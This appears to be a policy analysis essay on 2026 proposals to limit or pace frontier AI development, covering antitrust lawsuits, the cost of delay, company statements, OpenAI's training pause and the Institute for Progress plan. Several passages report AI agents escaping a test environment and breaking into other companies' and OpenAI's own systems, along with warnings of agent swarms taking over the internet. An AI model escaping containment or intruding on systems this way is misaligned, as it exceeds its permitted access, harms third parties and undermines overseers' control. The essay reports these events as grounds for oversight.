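If companies set the collective limit that OpenAI suggested in 2023 among themselves, it would be closest to the pausing agreement, but it might be even harder to defend in court. Alaga and Schuett's pause starts with evidence that a model is dangerous, whereas a growth limit would hold back even models that had passed every test, much as a cartel's quotas hold back production. The companies could answer that they had limited only the compute for training and could still sell their models to any number of customers, but it is uncertain how a court would see this.

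Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, argues that firm commitments, inspections and penalties make a pause more likely to work, but also prove that the companies have an agreement, which could expose them to antitrust claims. Appealing to safety might not protect them. In the 1970s, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, because the harm could be catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who weren't customers. Even so, a company's lawyers might advise against risking years of litigation and triple damages.

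That risk became real on 18 September 2026, when four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down and that customers would get less for their money. Huamani reported that the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for rules or an exemption.

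According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the plaintiffs are relying on public statements and press reports, and they have no contract or internal documents. Amodei had written that companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver for some safety conversations, and Altman had replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one. The plaintiffs argue that this exchange shows the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead. If the companies had signed a growth limit, the plaintiffs would have a much easier case.

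The companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration's term "moat-digging" suggests that the companies want to protect themselves from competition. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Senator Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption.

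Official guidance has more support than an antitrust exemption. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research group, welcomed the inquiry into collaboration between competitors that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission opened on 23 February 2026. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a panel of antitrust experts considered whether companies that agree to slow down for safety need special protection. Most opposed an exemption but saw value in guidance, such as letters in which the Justice Department reviews a particular plan. One panelist feared that if safety could excuse a loss of competition, other social goals would soon be accepted as excuses too. Guidance would give companies only limited reassurance, because state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can sue regardless of what federal officials decide.

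The antitrust objection is serious for any private agreement to slow down or stop, and especially for a growth limit that doesn't depend on evidence of danger. It mostly doesn't apply when the government imposes the limit, because companies that obey a law aren't conspiring. If Congress passed the draft SAFE AI Act and officials used it to require a limit on capability growth, complying would carry little risk under the Sherman Act.

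### Lives lost to delay

If advanced AI can cure diseases, people will die waiting for it. Amodei wrote that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Unlike the antitrust problem, this harm would remain even if every government agreed to the limit and every company obeyed it.

Carlsmith discusses a paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), who considered only the interests of people alive today and assumed that a safe superintelligence would greatly extend their lives. Bostrom concluded that a delay of a few years might be worthwhile, but not one of a decade or more. What matters most in his model is how quickly delay reduces the risk, even if the risk is very high at the start. A simple version of the reasoning says that another year of delay is worthwhile if:

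r0 − r1 > d × (1 − r1)

Here r0 is the risk that superintelligence kills everyone if developers build it now, r1 is the risk if they wait a year, and d is a person's chance of dying of something else during that year.

Carlsmith puts d, the yearly risk of death, at 0.75%, based on about 60 million deaths a year among 8 billion people. At that rate, a year's delay that lowered the risk from superintelligence to 10% would be worthwhile if the risk had started above about 10.7%. Bostrom uses 2.5%, which assumes that people have an average of 40 years left, so the risk would have to start above 12.25%. Carlsmith's figure seems better for a short delay because it reflects how many people die each year. Over several decades, the death rate of today's population would rise as people aged.

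Carlsmith also gives great weight to future generations. For them, the main danger of waiting is that some other catastrophe, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, destroys civilization first. He estimates the chance of this at about 0.1% a year, so delay would be justified even if each year reduced the risk from AI only slightly. He thinks several years of restraint would easily meet that standard if the world could coordinate perfectly. But he criticizes campaigners who would wait for something like a formal proof of safety, or who favor restraint even if the risk is 1% or less, without asking how much another year would help.

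The harm from a growth limit depends heavily on when it begins. If superintelligence is three years away and software keeps improving at the middle rate in the table, a limit of 2x a year would delay it by about 1.6 years. At current death rates, about 95 million people would die in that time, though even a superintelligence could hardly prevent all those deaths immediately. For people alive today, the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk by about 1.2 percentage points, or 4 points using Bostrom's death rate.

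If superintelligence were ten years away, the same limit would delay it by more than five years. The risk would then have to fall by about 4 points using Carlsmith's figure, or 13 using Bostrom's. Much of that delay would also come early, when extra time is less useful. The harm from delay is therefore a better argument against an early, strict growth limit than against one that starts loose and tightens as models become more dangerous.

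## How do the companies' 2026 calls for pacing differ from the 2023 proposal?

In May 2023, OpenAI suggested limiting the growth of frontier AI capability to "a certain rate per year". In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than a thousand AI company employees called for "pacing", by which they meant being able to slow development if AI systems took over AI research and progress became too fast to control. In their main statements from June to early September, they did not name a yearly rate or ask anyone else to choose one.

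### Why the companies returned to the idea

AI companies had begun using AI for much of their own research. In June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reported in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, although Favaro and Clark thought this almost certainly overstated the real gain.

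Anthropic also gives each new model the same task of speeding up the code that trains a small AI model. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code run about 3 times as fast. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it run 4 times as fast.

Claude was less impressive at deciding what to try next. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour and asked its models what they would have done instead. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, preferred the newest model's suggestion 64% of the time. But in 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Favaro and Clark saw this ability to choose the next step as the main gap between current AI and a system that could design its own successor.

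In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company's research staff were getting 3.1 days of work from AI agents for every day of human work. People still had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

The companies had a more immediate reason for concern from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into other companies' systems. Anthropic and OpenAI had published their statements in June, but the employees published theirs a week after OpenAI disclosed the incident.

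### What each statement asked for

Favaro and Clark wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". Anthropic expected to use that option if other developers near the frontier did the same and everyone could verify it. A meaningful slowdown would need several well-funded laboratories in more than one country to stop under the same conditions. They would also have to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic left those questions open and promised to work on verification and hold discussions with outsiders. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* that the company was urging a global pause, which goes further than Favaro and Clark did.

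Four days later, OpenAI returned to its old idea of an international organization. Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki, who had succeeded Ilya Sutskever as chief scientist, wrote in *Built for broad benefit* (2026) that such a body should make coordinated action possible, "including slowing frontier development when needed". They also listed an automated AI researcher first among OpenAI's three main goals, and thought AI might be doing a significant share of the company's research by March 2028. They argued that people would need such systems to make enough progress on safety.

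The employees' statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), followed on 28 July. The signatories asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. According to The Decoder, the nonprofits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI helped organize the statement. Axios reported that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording.

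The statement had 1,171 signatures in an early version and 1,324 in a later one described by the programmer and blogger Simon Willison. Amodei and Pachocki signed, and so did Sutskever, who had co-written the 2023 post on a yearly limit and now runs another AI company. Mowshowitz quoted a count that put signatories at nearly 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies.

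In September, OpenAI's leaders went further. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) wrote that no lab had solved safety well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies had shared safety standards. He thought governments should then make those standards mandatory, so that a developer who failed to meet them could not continue.

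Three days later, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, set out the company's policy in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). He wanted Congress to pass mandatory safety rules based on what models can do, covering only the handful of leading laboratories. He also wanted international standards for when development should slow or stop, and said OpenAI would work with its rivals on voluntary standards without waiting for a government. He thought developers should slow the growth of capability if they could not meet a safety standard any other way.

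On 12 September, the four biggest laboratories all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Amodei had already published an essay urging companies to slow down. He warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Anthropic plans to publish a framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, which might include a rate.

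### How these compare with May 2023

| | Trigger | What would slow | Yearly rate | Enforcer | Who moves first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2023 | None stated | Frontier capability | Yes, but no figure | A new organization | Not stated |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Left open | Frontier development | No | Left open, but developers must be able to check on each other | Leading developers, together |
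| Altman and Pachocki, June 2026 | "When needed" | Frontier development | No | An international organization | Not stated |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Left open | Automated AI development | No | Left open | The US government, by supporting work on the tools |
| Pachocki and Lehane, September 2026 | Safety standards that developers can't yet meet | Scaling and the growth of capability | No | Auditors, governments or international bodies | Companies, voluntarily |

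The biggest change is that a yearly limit would hold developers back even if nobody made a decision, whereas the 2026 proposals would let them go as fast as they liked until someone decided it was time to slow down. In this respect pacing is closer to the companies' own safety policies than to a growth limit, although it would apply to all the leading developers together.

The companies' 2026 calls are easier to support than the 2023 proposal because they don't require agreement on how dangerous AI is today. But like the "surgical" pause Scott Alexander described in 2023, they rely on recognizing the right moment to act, and automated research could leave little time for that.

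The 2026 statements also don't specify a unit for measuring growth. Lehane came closest to the 2023 wording when he wrote about slowing the growth of capability, but he meant this as a way to meet a safety standard and didn't propose a maximum rate.

Two of these texts contain a good argument for limiting compute, though the writers don't draw that conclusion. Favaro and Clark expect that if AI systems can build their own successors, the pace of progress will depend on how much compute the systems have and how quickly they find ways to use it better. Pachocki thinks that computing power drives progress in AI, and that important new algorithms tend to come from people with access to a lot of it. If they are right, limiting the growth of a company's total compute would slow automated research fairly directly. Limiting only the largest training run would do less, because it wouldn't restrict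 experiments.

The two companies initially differed on who should slow down first. In June, Anthropic wrote that one laboratory could pause immediately, but that this would mostly change who was in the lead. OpenAI's Pachocki wanted companies to slow down voluntarily before shared standards existed, and OpenAI had already tried this by the time he called for it.

### What happened when OpenAI slowed down

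On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research systems, OpenAI shut down the service in which models run code during training. It soon restored the service with much tighter restrictions. For two weeks it also stopped reinforcement learning on the newest models it planned to release. Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for good results.

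*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI was pausing frontier training and moving resources to safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a narrower pause, in which some research resumed under the new controls while other work stayed on hold. On 18 August, OpenAI still hadn't started its largest planned reinforcement learning run. It was doing smaller runs first to see how the model behaved and whether the safeguards worked.

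A second set of restrictions began on 7 August, when OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its next model, Astra, might have critical cyberattack abilities. Staff could then use Astra only in more secure research systems. Over the following week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%. The increase offset about 85% of the decrease.

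These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the chips in the workloads OpenAI analyzed, and that their share fell to about a tenth. The total fell by only about 2%. The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* concluded that the compute had "moved rather than stopped". OpenAI wrote that compute remains valuable under new controls and will naturally go to other uses.

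The figures cover one week and one type of training at one company, so they are limited evidence about what a national rule would do. The July restrictions, by contrast, applied to the system that many training runs depended on, and total compute for reinforcement learning fell sharply. Researchers could easily get around a restriction on one class of model by working on another, but they couldn't do much when the shared system was off. A limit that covered only the largest models would probably have the same weakness as the August restrictions.

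OpenAI also expanded its monitoring of AI agents on a lasting basis. This monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the activity it monitors. Still, the company released Astra on 3 September, less than a month after the second restrictions began. In August, The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that Anthropic saw no need to slow its own work, but Anthropic later delayed training its next model.

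### An attempt to define pacing

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that promotes innovation, made the most detailed attempt to turn the employees' request into policy. It called "pacing" a vague term that could cover many policies. It also examined the beliefs behind the request and found reasonable evidence that companies were getting close to automating AI research, but less evidence about how much this would speed up progress. Anthropic's tests showed its recent Mythos models improving faster than the earlier trend, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speedup as of August.

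IFP proposed pacing in two steps. Experts would first work out which kinds of automated AI research could cause severe harm, and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move compute and staff from that research to other work, such as running existing models for customers, developing new applications, making AI safer, or making society better able to withstand attacks. IFP didn't think the evidence justified doing this yet, but wanted the plans ready in case progress suddenly accelerated.

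In a footnote, IFP suggested that a threshold could be a set amount of "capability improvement over time", measured on tests that models have not yet mastered. This is close to OpenAI's 2023 idea, but IFP gave it only as an illustration. Another was an AI system finding an efficient way to break a widely used form of encryption.

The effect of such a threshold would depend on its level. The top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index now rises by about 14 points a year. A threshold of 28 points a year would let companies double that pace before they reached it, while a growth limit of 7 points a year would force them to slow down immediately.

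IFP would accept something like the first of these. It wrote that paced research "might still involve much faster improvements in AI capabilities than today", and its example of excessive speed was a daily jump as large as the one that came with Claude Mythos. Pacing of this kind would prevent the most extreme acceleration, but it would do little to address the concern that AI is already advancing too fast for safety researchers or legislators to keep up.

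OpenAI's experience in August suggests the second step is necessary. When the company restricted Astra, much of the freed compute apparently went into training and experiments with other models. If governments wanted that compute to go to safety research or customers, they would have to give companies a reason to use it that way. IFP left the details to guidelines CAISI would write.

Most of IFP's 23 recommendations are preparations. It wanted Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year, and companies to disclose more about how much of their research AI had taken over. It also proposed a consortium to develop ways of checking how a data center uses its chips, because barely 50 people in the world were working on the problem. IFP warned that without such methods, countries might be able to enforce an agreement only through large-scale inspections or by shutting down data centers, and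 pacing could become "a euphemism for pausing".

### Can anyone trust the companies?

Anthropic, then worth $965 billion, published its June statement a week after confidentially filing for a stock market listing. Nolan reported that some observers suspected it of using talk of self-improving AI to excite investors. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had earlier accused Anthropic of trying to slow its rivals through regulation, which the company denied.

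Warning that people may lose control of a product is a risky way to attract investors. But Anthropic's conditional promise is weak evidence of sincerity, because it requires nothing of the company unless all its main rivals verifiably slow down too. Delays that a company imposes on itself are better evidence because they set back its work immediately. OpenAI's two-week pause is some evidence of sincerity, though OpenAI had little choice but to act after its own agents had broken into its systems.

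The companies' lobbying record is a stronger objection. Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member, wrote that technology companies have long said one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, he pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts.

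Lehane wrote that OpenAI supported independent audits in the Massachusetts bill. He also endorsed four California bills and said the company had changed its mind about some of them because of recent jumps in capability. But he endorsed them only after the legislature had passed all four, when they needed just the governor's signature. A better test will be whether OpenAI supports a strict federal bill while opponents can still weaken it.

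People can distrust the companies and still support pacing. On 4 September the New York State Assembly (2026) published a statement by the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws. The lawmakers thought coordinated pacing was probably the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe and urged the laboratories to work together on it. A week later, Altman told OpenAI's staff that he might try to arrange a voluntary pause with rivals, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

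### Is the request too vague?

In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) called the employees' wording careful and "slightly vague". Nate Soares, who had criticized OpenAI's 2023 plans, thought the statement played down the danger. He objected to the phrase "emerging risks", which could refer either to current models that sometimes break into other companies or to future ones that might replace humanity. He also doubted that ordinary security measures could contain a superintelligence.

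Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was deliberately ambiguous but thought this was the right choice. He argued that people who disagreed about the size of the danger could all support preparing for it, but that far fewer would have signed a call to slow down immediately. The signatories' comments suggest he was right. One OpenAI employee wrote that he was not in favor of stopping, while another, Micah Carroll, thought the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban.

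The vagueness of the employees' request therefore helped the organizers collect signatures, but it will be a problem in any negotiation. A government could fund some research on verification and truthfully claim to have done what the employees asked. In 2023, OpenAI did not specify a number for the limit, but it made clear that an agreement would need one.

Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, found the argument in Pachocki's essay circular. Pachocki wrote that the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly was to defend against other dangerous AI, yet he also wanted companies to slow down. He partly answered this objection by warning that the need for defenses must not become an excuse for recklessness, but he gave no rule for deciding when a new model would add more protection than danger.

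### Would China agree?

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, "We can't pause because the Chinese won't pause." He thought nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead in AI. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* reported that China had called the campaign a "Cold War tactic".

The Internet Governance Project (IGP), a group of researchers at Georgia Tech, made a more general argument against Anthropic's proposal. It argued that rival governments would not trust each other enough to stop, or to let outsiders inspect their technology, and that even if inspectors caught a powerful country cheating, the others could not make it comply. IGP had once tried to promote a neutral international body to identify who was behind cyberattacks, and found that people knew what such a body should do but governments wouldn't commit to it. It therefore expected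 Anthropic's research on verification to miss the main obstacle.

Anthropic had acknowledged much of this. Favaro and Clark wrote that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, that cheating would be very tempting, and that earlier arms control systems took decades to build. Research on verification is still worth doing. It can't make a government want an agreement, but a government that already wants one may refuse to sign if it can't check that the other side is complying.

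IFP thought the United States and China might cooperate because the dangers of automated AI research cross borders. It noted that American and Chinese companies had both signed the 2024 Seoul safety commitments, and that the United States and the Soviet Union had verified arms agreements while remaining enemies. It wanted American officials to use the new dialogue with China to develop shared guidelines and discuss ways to verify them.

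However, IFP also wanted to extend the American lead from about eight months, by its estimate, to possibly two years or more. It recommended tighter export controls on chips and chip-making equipment. IFP argued that a bigger lead would give the United States more time to manage the risks and more influence in negotiations. A bigger lead could also confirm Chinese suspicions that pacing is a way to keep China behind. A growth limit with the same rate for every country would raise the same suspicion because it would preserve the American lead.

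Even without China, companies would be under strong pressure to keep going. Cheng (2026) observed in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* that other forces were still pushing for acceleration. In July, Axios reported that roughly 40% of the stock market depended on optimism about AI, so a slowdown could be costly for many people outside AI companies.
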